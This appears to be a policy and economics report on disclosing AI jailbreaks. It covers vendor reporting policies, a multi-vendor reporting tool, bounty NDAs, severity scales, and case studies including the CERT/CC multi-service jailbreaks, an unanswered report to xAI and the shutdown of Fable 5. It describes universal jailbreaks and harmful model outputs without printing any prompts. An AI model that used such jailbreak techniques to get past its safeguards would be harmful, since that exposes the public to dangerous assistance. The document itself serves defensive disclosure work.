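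Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* directs concerns about content to a separate reporting route. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two options inside Google's product, a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting unlawful content. The button gave no acknowledgement, and the form came with no guarantee of action. Users could flag a particular answer through either option, but not explain the method that produced it, which Google would need to know to train a classifier.

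OpenAI has argued, much as Google has, that safety issues with models don't suit bug bounties because they are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. Yet it pays for universal jailbreaks in biology. OpenAI may therefore decide what to pay for based more on a flaw's severity than on whether it can fix the flaw.

Some people who find jailbreaks classify them differently. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, treats universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* and promises to tell developers before publishing. One of its conditions for a security vulnerability is that a specific, feasible fix exists. Transluce and Google could therefore agree that a jailbreak is dangerous but disagree about whether it belongs in a security programme.

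### Comparison with incidents and research

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and with papers from four security conferences. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. Policies and research both concentrated on technical attacks.

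Vendors were also slow to update their rules. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which became widely known after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the survey. The incident database depends on news stories and public submissions, so it probably misses most criminal uses of jailbreaks that nobody notices. Security conferences naturally publish technical work. The mismatch is a reason for vendors to accept more kinds of report, but it doesn't show how much harm jailbreaks cause compared with other flaws.

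### Reporting a jailbreak in someone else's product

Among model providers, 48% mentioned AI flaws in their policies, compared with 17% of other vendors. This gap matters for products built on another company's model. Someone who jailbreaks a tutoring site may not know which company's model it uses, and the site's policy probably won't say where to report the problem. If they report it to the site and the site ignores it, the provider may never hear about a flaw that affects all its other deployers.

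Piao and colleagues recommend that app vendors either forward such reports to the model provider or name the AI services they use and link to those services' policies. Publishing a link takes less work, but some deployers may not want competitors to know which model they use, and forwarding would keep that private. Forwarding would also help with flaws that come partly from the deployer's system prompt, because the deployer could check the prompt before involving the provider.

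### Sending one report to many vendors

Reporting is harder still when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a system that 34 authors proposed for such flaws in 2025. The proposal includes a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith researchers, disclosure programmes that cover safety as well as security, and a centre to pass reports to everyone affected. The form would include how often the bad output appears, which would help providers test their jailbreak fixes.

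The FLARE-AI paper, by Longpre and colleagues, surveys 12 existing reporting systems. Four belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the rest to coordinators, incident databases and other organisations that accept reports about many companies' systems. Three of the 12 let people report anonymously, nine allow public disclosure, and eight have some process for coordinating with other organisations. The forms range from 7 fields for OpenAI's security bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, which collects reports of attacks on AI systems.

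The eight organisations that have a process for coordination may not use it for every report. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, though some sharing may be invisible to outsiders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but nobody publishes how much they use it.

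In practice, the person who finds a flaw has to tell each affected developer about it. Researchers asked Longpre and colleagues where to report flaws affecting several developers, and the answer was often to fill out several different forms. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more, so an unpaid researcher might reasonably stop after the first.

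To design a better system, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including nine from AI developers. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. Some security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found.

Reporters using the resulting tool, FLARE-AI, first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool directs people with such material to the authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Other reporters fill in six required fields and can complete up to 30. The tool then produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models and type of flaw.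 The reporter can send the report to all the recipients they choose at once, or download it without sending it.

Much of this planned routing did not work when Zhu and colleagues released the demo on July 1, 2026. The demo delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it gave the reporter a list of recipients and a file to send. As of early December, the developers do not appear to have announced that full routing is working.

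FLARE-AI connects to CERT/CC's reporting platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on their models. They could also issue CVE identifiers, which would give deployers a common reference for a jailbreak.

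For a dangerous jailbreak, sending the report to CERT/CC first may be safer than sending it to every recipient at once. A reporter can state a planned publication date in FLARE-AI, but recipients who have not agreed to an embargo may not follow it. But if CERT/CC turns the case down, the reporter would still have to contact the vendors.

There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up fixes. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work flaws that spread through fine-tuning or through products that call another company's model. For now, the tool is better suited to telling several large providers about a jailbreak than to finding everyone who deploys their models.

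### Who else a finder may tell

A finder may have signed an agreement that bars them from using even a perfect routing tool. The table compares the terms of the three main programmes that accept jailbreaks, as published or described in July and August 2026.

| Programme | Who can report | Can the finder publish? | Can the finder tell another vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | No general right to | Unclear |
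| Anthropic, weapons | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Yes, after agreeing the timing | Yes |

OpenAI's NDA for its April bounty covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. When the programme became continuous in July, OpenAI limited testing to GPT-5.6 from July 27 and announced that it would tell participating researchers about later changes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the announcement whether the bounty now covers GPT-6.2.

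Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that keeping a jailbreak secret until it is fixed prevents harm. But they object that these agreements have no end date and don't clearly allow a finder to warn a second vendor. Someone who reports a biological jailbreak to OpenAI and then discovers that it works on Claude might break the agreement by telling Anthropic. Joining both programmes might not solve this, because the first agreement could still cover the finding.

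They propose that NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want exceptions for governments and other affected vendors. The exception for vendors seems easier to justify because it would let other vendors protect their users without public disclosure, although the original vendor would have to trust a competitor with details of its weaknesses.

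Some of Anthropic's other rules are more open but still ambiguous. A version of its bug-bounty policy on HackerOne supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to tell any third party about a flaw until they receive written confirmation. It also allows them to report similar vulnerabilities elsewhere. If a jailbreak works on both Anthropic's model and another company's, the policy doesn't make clear whether telling the other company counts as disclosing Anthropic's flaw or reporting a similar one.

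People outside these programmes have fewer options. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that someone who has found a weapons-related jailbreak and will not sign an NDA has nowhere safe to report it. This may be slightly too strong, because Anthropic invited reports of model safety problems by email in August 2024, and in May 2025 it began accepting reports of universal biological-weapons jailbreaks found on public forums. But the 2025 route covers jailbreaks that are already public, so secrecy has largely failed by the time they are reported.

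Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. OpenAI's public safety bounty also excludes them, though OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix.

Providers also decide for themselves how serious a report is, often using criteria that the finder cannot see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this lets providers play down embarrassing findings. It could also delay fixes for a shared jailbreak if one provider rates it as urgent and another as minor, as happened with the Dolby flaw on Android phones. However, Piao and colleagues found that four of the nine most supportive vendors published severity ratings specifically for AI flaws, and Anthropic has since published its draft scale for cyber jailbreaks.

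### Written rules and actual responses

These rules don't show how quickly a vendor acts. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of policies mentioning AI included a commitment about response times, compared with 31% of other policies. Some vendors promised a response within 90 days, while others promised only to reply as soon as possible. A vendor can reply quickly and still take months to fix the problem, and the researchers did not check whether vendors kept their promises. They also could not observe private bounties or internal testing, so a company with poor public rules might still fix jailbreaks quickly.

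SpaceXAI gives an email address for model safety issues, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply after using it to report a universal jailbreak. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has personal contacts at several developers and tests models for some of them. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers dispute FAR.AI's severity ratings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Both have a stake in better terms for people who find jailbreaks, and their experience may not be typical. But their account covers what happens after a report, which a survey of policies cannot.

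One proposal is for an independent body to publish how long each model's fixes take, much as Project Zero does for software flaws. For jailbreaks, the record should also include when the provider first acknowledged the report and when it told its deployers. A provider might fix its own app within a day but take another month to warn companies that need to retrain a derivative model, and a single "fixed" date would not show that delay.

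## Case reports of jailbreaks reported in 2025 and 2026

Few jailbreak reports have enough public documentation to trace, but three do. In spring 2025 CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure of two jailbreaks that worked on most of the major chat services. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to xAI. In June 2026 a report by Amazon researchers led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 three days after its release.

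### Two jailbreaks that worked on most chat services

David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported a jailbreak that worked on several companies' services with almost the same wording. The CERT Coordination Center published a notice covering both, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025). Kuzsmar's jailbreak affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. Liddle's affected all of these except Meta AI.

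CERT/CC published the notice on April 25, 2025, but the vendors did not all get the same warning.

| Vendor | Date of CERT/CC's notification | Days until publication | Vendor statement in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Dated March 27 |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X | April 8 | 17 | None |

Five vendors had slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45 days, while X had well under half that. The notice doesn't explain the late notifications. CERT/CC may have had trouble finding the right contact, since it lists X as the vendor although xAI trains Grok. A vendor that needed 30 days to prepare a fix could have met the publication date if CERT/CC had contacted it in March, but not if it first heard on April 8.

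It is hard to tell what the vendors fixed. CERT/CC writes that "various affected vendors" have provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the only statement in the vendor table is from DeepSeek, which promises general improvements and doesn't mention a specific fix. The table lists the other six vendors' status as "Unknown", though some of them may have replied privately or changed their services without a public statement. The notice doesn't include dates for any fixes or the jailbreak's success rates before and after them.

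DeepSeek's entry is also misleading. The table lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Kuzsmar's jailbreak, while the text above it names DeepSeek among the affected services. DeepSeek said in its statement that the model had made up the internal settings that the report's example seemed to reveal. It therefore considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. DeepSeek did not deny that someone could get past its safeguards, but an administrator who read only the table could easily think that it had.

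CERT/CC names Copilot as affected, but its vendor table has no row for Microsoft. Copilot is the clearest example of a downstream product because Microsoft built it largely on OpenAI's models, yet it is the one with no record of a notification. Microsoft may still have heard about the jailbreaks from OpenAI or through another channel.

The notice also lists chat services, not models or versions, and gives no CVE identifier. The operator of a tutoring site that uses an OpenAI model through the API could not tell from the notice whether the site was affected, or whether a change to ChatGPT also applied to the API. DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral publish open-weight models as well, and changes to their own chat services would not protect copies that other people run.

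Still, this case is the closest of the three to ordinary coordinated disclosure. Two people with no special access got seven vendors notified, and no single vendor controlled when the notice was published.

### The report that xAI did not answer

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's email address for model safety issues. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the email included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of help with a chemical weapon. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sent only an automated reply. The email apparently contained enough detail to show that the problem was serious, so a lack of detail probably doesn't explain why xAI sent no further reply.

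*From safety research prompt to cross model universal* appears to be a first-hand account of the same jailbreak. Its author found the jailbreak in September 2025 while working at MATS, the AI safety research programme where Barton-Cooper is a research manager, and began contacting vendors that month. The author got it working reliably on one model in two to three hours, and after about three days had confirmed that it worked on three of the four frontier models at the time.

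Someone else independently developed and posted a similar but not identical jailbreak prompt that worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. This is one of the few documented cases of a jailbreak being rediscovered. The author says their own prompt was only slightly older than the public one. If so, secrecy would have protected users from this general approach only briefly, even with a responsive vendor.

Grok 4 was among the easiest models to break with this jailbreak between September and November 2025. When the author later tested 23 models from seven providers, newer Grok models mostly resisted it. xAI may have read the report and fixed the flaw, but it has not confirmed this, and a general improvement to its safeguards would produce the same result. Any fix came between late 2025 and the summer of 2026.

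Even a deliberate fix would have had limited value, because an attacker who lost Barton-Cooper's jailbreak could cheaply replace it at the $58 that Timm and colleagues estimated for Grok 4.5.

In the same tests, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a fully harmful answer to all 179 prompts when the author used the jailbreak, while three newer Claude models gave none. The author attributes the improvement to better safety training and to classifiers. A product pinned to the older model would not have received the better training, and Snowflake kept selling that model after Anthropic retired it. Several older open-weight models also complied with nearly every prompt. The author ran each configuration once and had an AI model score the answers, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

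Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage vendors from replying. Legal scholars have warned that a developer's record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. There is no direct evidence that this fear affected xAI, and having too few staff to answer reports would explain its silence equally well.

A coordinator such as CERT/CC would have given Barton-Cooper more leverage, because it normally publishes a flaw when the vendor doesn't respond. X might still not have answered, since its entry in VU#667211 has no statement either.

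### How Claude Fable 5 went offline and came back

The Fable 5 case is much better documented, mainly because the government intervened.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| By June 12 | Amazon researchers report a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the White House learns of it |
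| June 12 | The US government bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic shuts off both for everyone |
| June 15 | An outside expert who has read the report publishes an account of it |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls, and Anthropic announces a new classifier |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own platforms |

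The order arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday and covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

Nobody has published a full account of who told whom. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the administration about the findings. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that it was unclear why Amazon tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic. CNAS writes that the order came when Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model".

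That standard is demanding if Anthropic first heard of the problem after the public release. Ming and colleagues' partly automated system takes 16 to 24 hours to retrain a guardrail, not counting any release review, and Fable 5 had been public for only three days. But Amazon's researchers may have found the problem earlier, because Amazon was also a partner in Project Glasswing, the programme that gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos models for defensive work. Without the date of the first contact, it is impossible to say how long Anthropic had to act.

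The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic did not say how many more, so a deployer could not estimate how many of its customers' requests the classifier would refuse. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, according to Anthropic.

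When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. If those answers are as harmless as Anthropic believes, the new classifier mainly adds false alarms, but if they are dangerous, sending the requests to Opus 4.8 partly defeats the fix.

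Eighteen days passed between the order and the announcement of the classifier. Training probably took a small part of that time, given how quickly researchers have retrained other classifiers. Anthropic says it spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. The government let some organisations use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. This suggests official approval took longer than the engineering.

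The shutdown took effect for deployers faster than any patch could have, because every product that called Fable 5, including those on cloud platforms, lost access at once. It also had the effect of an embargo, because nobody could try the jailbreak on Fable 5 in the 16 days between the public account of it and the repaired model's return. But the shutdown also stopped all legitimate use of a model that Anthropic describes as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

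The models' return was less uniform, because Anthropic gave no date for the cloud platforms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the cloud release as still in progress. Deployers that bought Fable 5 through Amazon therefore knew less about when their products would work again than those that bought it directly from Anthropic.

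Later evidence about the safeguards is mostly favourable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published four weeks after the return, reports that Fable 5's safeguards held in FAR.AI's tests. Those tests did not repeat Amazon's technique, so they don't confirm the 99% figure. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Anthropic has retrained a separate classifier to block far fewer harmless biology requests. The extra false alarms in coding may therefore be temporary, although cybersecurity is harder because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things.

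### How serious the Fable 5 jailbreak was

The government has revealed very little about why it considered the jailbreak dangerous. According to Anthropic, the order gave no details of the security concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence by June 12. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner", which does not explain what an attacker could do with the jailbreak. Security professionals who opposed the order understood the government to be arguing that Fable 5 gave attackers abilities they could not get from other models.

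Anthropic denied this from the start. On June 12 it described the finding as a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could check it.

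Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argues that the researchers asked for ordinary defensive work and so did not bypass the safeguards. She says they used code with publicly known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. If so, the report cannot show whether Fable 5 would find unknown flaws in real software, an ability that would be much more useful to an attacker.

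The dispute may partly be about what to call the same output. Moussouris describes scripts that test whether a patch works. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the problem was Fable 5's ability to write "proofs of concept", code that demonstrates a flaw. A script that checks a patch often has to trigger the flaw first, so defenders and attackers could use similar code.

Moussouris also argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic's classifier is partial evidence against this, since it blocks the reported technique almost every time. But it also raises more false alarms during debugging, which is the kind of drawback she predicted, and Anthropic has not published how well it handles variants of the technique.

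An unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether her technical account is correct. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her account is still the only detailed one from an outsider, and she believed that no other outside expert had read the report.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the export controls. Kahn counted about 100 signatories on June 15, and Axios reported nearly 150 a day later. According to Moussouris, the other signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their signatures are weak evidence about what it contained. They better support the letter's more general claim that security teams already use other models, including open-weight ones, for similar work.

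CNAS treats the severity as unresolved. It reports that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5, whereas Anthropic understood that officials had received one potential jailbreak. According to Anthropic's launch documents, which CNAS cites, the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and extended this to longer autonomous tasks within days. Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak could still be true if the institute's technique worked only on a limited range of requests.

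A separate dispute the same week had a similar cause. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. No neutral body was responsible for deciding who was right.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's view that the Amazon finding was minor. Two accounts that differ on other points agree that other models could do the same work. The main reason for doubt is that the government may have had evidence it did not publish.

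### Two proposals for scoring severity

Anthropic and CNAS both responded to the dispute by proposing ways to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July, after working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Each level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

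Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Output that an expert has to sort through to find the useful parts scores lower.
- **Breadth** is how many targets or types of attack the technique works on. A jailbreak that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
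- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores 0.

If capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the scorer adds up the four results to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no near-term fix, combines dangerously with another jailbreak, or has already led to something severe, such as the discovery of a previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

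Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows the effect of putting capability gain first. The same jailbreak and answer would have scored high in December 2021 but would score 0 today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

The rating of Amazon's report on this scale would depend first on capability gain. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the gain is 0 and the report is CJS-0. If the government was right that Fable 5 offered something unique, the other axes count too, and some would be high once the technique was public. The scale would not have settled the dispute over capability gain by itself, but both sides would have known which test could resolve it.

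Because the severity scale includes discoverability, publishing a jailbreak raises its score. A provider that fixes high-scoring jailbreaks first therefore has less reason to hurry while the finder keeps the jailbreak secret. Arora, Telang and Xu model the same incentive problem. A provider could avoid it by scoring each secret jailbreak as if it were about to leak.

CNAS proposes four axes of its own, which overlap with Anthropic's but are not limited to cybersecurity.

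| What the axis measures | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak provides | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How many people could get or use it | Discoverability, ease of weaponisation | Diffusion |
| Whether it works in one exchange, a long conversation or an autonomous task | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that works for one answer may fail over the many steps of a cyberattack, and Anthropic's scale captures this only indirectly.

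CNAS proposes making the assessment part of a government process. CAISI and the National Security Agency would meet providers each month to review whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. They would also take in jailbreak reports, reproduce and score the jailbreaks, and choose a proportionate response. Responses could include a patch, identity checks for users or a complete shutdown, and the government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. A process like this might have prevented the confusion of June 2026. But the government would also authorise public disclosure, and it would be judging disputes to which it was a party, like the one over Fable 5.

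Neither proposal counts downstream exposure, which is how many deployments a jailbreak affects and how hard they are to fix. Anthropic's breadth and CNAS's universality count tasks and requests, not products, and CNAS's diffusion counts potential attackers. Suppose two jailbreaks are equally powerful, easy to use and secret, but one works only on a hosted model and the other on an open-weight model with hundreds of derivatives. The provider could block the first for everyone within days, while some deployers of the open-weight model might never block the second. CNAS's axes would give both the same score. Anthropic's reviewers could score the open-weight jailbreak higher because it has no near-term fix, but the scale doesn't require them to count who is exposed.

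In 2025, CERT/CC called the two jailbreaks in VU#667211 low in severity on their own but wrote that the risk was higher because they affected so many services. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that includes the number of vendors and models a jailbreak affects. This is closer to what a coordinator needs, but it counts a model with one deployer the same as a model with ten thousand. A better measure would estimate how many deployments remain vulnerable after the provider's own fix.

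Anthropic's scale has had some influence since July. Barton-Cooper and Gleave endorsed it in August and asked other developers to extend it beyond cybersecurity. In November the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system considers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. Anthropic's draft includes the company's own scores for several hypothetical and historical examples. These illustrate how the scale is meant to work, but do not show whether different reviewers would give a jailbreak the same score.

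### Who knew, how long fixes took and what deployers learned

| Case | Who knew before the public did | Time to a fix | What deployers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| VU#667211 | Seven vendors, from three different dates | Unknown, though CERT/CC reports some changes by late April 2025 | The names of eight affected services |
| xAI | xAI and any other vendors the finder could reach | Unknown, and no confirmed fix | Nothing from xAI |
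| Fable 5 | Amazon, Anthropic, the US government and at least one outside expert | 18 days from the order to the announcement of a fix | The return date on Anthropic's platforms, the block rate and a warning about false alarms |

Deployers learned the most about Fable 5, because the shutdown made the problem impossible to hide, but they found out at the same time as everyone else. Anthropic later promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for testing and take part in a planned federal clearinghouse. It did not promise to notify deployers, who could use early notice to test their products for new refusals or add a temporary filter.

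The cases also don't show that the threat of publication speeds up fixes. CERT/CC had a publication date, but there is no record of when any vendor acted. xAI faced no announced deadline, and it is unclear whether it fixed the flaw. Anthropic was under far more pressure than a researcher or coordinator could normally apply, because it could not sell its newest model until the government was satisfied.

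Three cases are too few to estimate how often vendors ignore reports or how long a fix typically takes. For example, nobody published a test of whether the fix worked in a deployer's product in any of the three cases. Even if these cases were a random sample of jailbreak reports, finding no published tests would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 63% of reports, at the usual 5% threshold.

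These cases are not a random sample, and jailbreaks that vendors fix quickly and quietly are likely to be missing. One case became public because a coordinator publishes its cases, one because a finder was frustrated, and one because the government shut down a famous model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks, the same month CERT/CC sent most of its notifications. If that arrangement works well, the jailbreaks it helps fix would leave almost no public record.

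## Who should pay for coordination: economic models and current law

Coordinating a jailbreak fix takes work from many people, and most of them gain little from it. Economists have studied how software vendors and their customers could divide the cost of similar work, and recent laws assign some of the duties.

### What the work costs and who bears it now

Finding a dangerous jailbreak can take an expert days, and reporting it to every affected vendor could take another day or more. The finder does this work for free unless a bounty covers it.

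Someone then has to check the reports, which can take longer than finding the flaws. By August 26, 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 2,300 software flaws that its models found in open-source projects, but only 421 had a known patch, according to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026). Anthropic said its models had found more flaws and that human review limited the pace. Jailbreak reports may need even more checking, because a jailbreak can fail on one try and work on the next.

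Fixing a jailbreak can be cheap. Ming and colleagues' staff spend about two hours on each round of retraining. Staying ready to respond at any time costs much more. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5, and later announced a team to watch its main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock.

Deployers have to check that an update works and that their product still answers ordinary requests. If 1,000 deployers each spent four hours on this, they would spend 4,000 hours in total, 2,000 times as many as Ming's staff spent on the retraining.

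The largest cost may come from refusing harmless requests when a filter is made stricter. Suppose a new classifier wrongly refuses an extra 0.1% of 50 million harmless requests a day, and each refusal costs a user or deployer five cents. That would total $2,500 a day, or about $900,000 a year. These figures are invented, but they show how a small rise in wrongful refusals could cost far more than the $50,000 OpenAI offers for a universal jailbreak.

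| Cost | Who usually bears it now |
|---|---|
| Finding the jailbreak | The finder, or the provider through a bounty |
| Reporting it to several vendors | The finder |
| Checking reports | Providers and coordinators |
| Retraining a classifier | The provider |
| Retraining a self-hosted derivative | The deployer |
| Testing the update in a product | The deployer |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Users and deployers |

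### When provider and deployer update at different speeds

*Security Patch Management* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, 2008) models a vendor that decides how often to release patches and a customer that then decides how often to install them. Each release costs the vendor money, each round of updates costs the customer money, and unpatched flaws do damage in the meantime. Total cost is lowest when the customer installs each release as it comes out, because a patch gives no protection until it is installed, and attackers can study it in the meantime. But the two sides set their schedules separately, so they may not match.

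In an invented example, each release costs a provider 8, and each update costs its customer 82, mostly for testing. If the customer updates every *U* days, unfixed flaws cost it an average of 0.1*U* a day. If the provider releases a fix every *T* days, it loses business worth 0.08*T* a day to faster rivals. The rivals gain that business, so it isn't a loss to society. The two sides therefore minimise different sums:

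Provider: 8/*T* + 0.08*T*

Customer: 82/*U* + 0.1*U*, where *U* is a multiple of *T*

The provider releases a fix every 10 days, but the customer updates only every 30, so two out of three releases are wasted. The table compares this result with two ways of making the provider pay more.

| Arrangement | Provider releases every | Customer updates every | Cost to society per day |
|---|---|---|---|
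| Each pays its own costs | 10 days | 30 days | 6.5 |
| Provider pays half of the customer's losses from flaws | 12 days | 36 days | 6.5 |
| Provider pays 64 of the 82 that each update costs | 30 days | 30 days | 6.0 |

Liability for losses doesn't help here because it gives the customer less reason to update. Sharing the update cost makes the customer willing to install every release and keeps the provider from releasing fixes more often than is worthwhile. Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang likewise find that cost sharing alone can align the vendor's release schedule with customers' update schedule at the best level for society, while liability alone can do so only if the schedules already match. If customers already install every patch promptly but the vendor releases patches too slowly, liability can make it release them sooner.

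The provider in the example wouldn't volunteer to share costs. It would lose 3.2 a day and the customer would gain only 2.1, so the customer wouldn't accept a price rise large enough to cover the provider's loss. Half of that loss is business that goes to faster rivals. If all providers released new weights on a common schedule, that half would disappear and the two sides could agree on a price.

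Cost sharing is also less effective when the harm falls on outsiders, as it often does with jailbreaks. If the customer in the example suffered only a tenth of the harm and paid its own costs, it would update every 90 days. Even with the subsidy and a release every 30 days, it would do as well updating every 60 days as every 30.

The economic model is most useful for new weights, which a deployer has to test and adopt. It is less useful for a hosted classifier, which takes effect without any action by the deployer. A provider also shouldn't delay an urgent fix to keep to a schedule.

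### Liability for losses, liability for patching costs and standards

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares three policies. Under loss liability, the vendor compensates users for damage from attacks. Under patch liability, the vendor pays some or all of what users spend on installing patches. Under a security standard, the government sets a minimum investment in security. Users who don't patch make attacks more likely for everyone else.

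The best policy depends mainly on the cost of patching and the frequency of zero-day attacks, which happen before a patch exists. The vendor can change how secure its software is only in the long run.

| Policy | Short run | Long run, zero-day attacks rare | Long run, zero-day attacks common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss liability | Doesn't help | Can increase security and welfare | Doesn't help |
| Patch liability | Can help if patching is expensive and zero-day attacks are rare, or if patching is cheap and they are common | Full liability can be the best level | Partial liability is the best policy if patching is fairly cheap, but doesn't help if patching is expensive |
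| Security standard | Not applicable | Can be better than either kind of liability | Worse than partial patch liability if patching is fairly cheap |

Loss liability performs poorly because a vendor can limit what it owes by having fewer users. August's *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* explains that the vendor tends to raise its price, so some people who would have benefited from the software go without it. This can reduce welfare even when the vendor invests more in security.

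This objection is weaker for jailbreaks. In the economic model, losses fall on the vendor's own users, who can consider the risk before buying, but the victim of an attack planned with a jailbroken AI model made no such decision. If some uses of an AI model endanger outsiders, a policy that discourages those uses could be beneficial. But a provider might respond by cutting off whole groups of legitimate customers, such as small biology companies, because it cannot tell which of them are risky.

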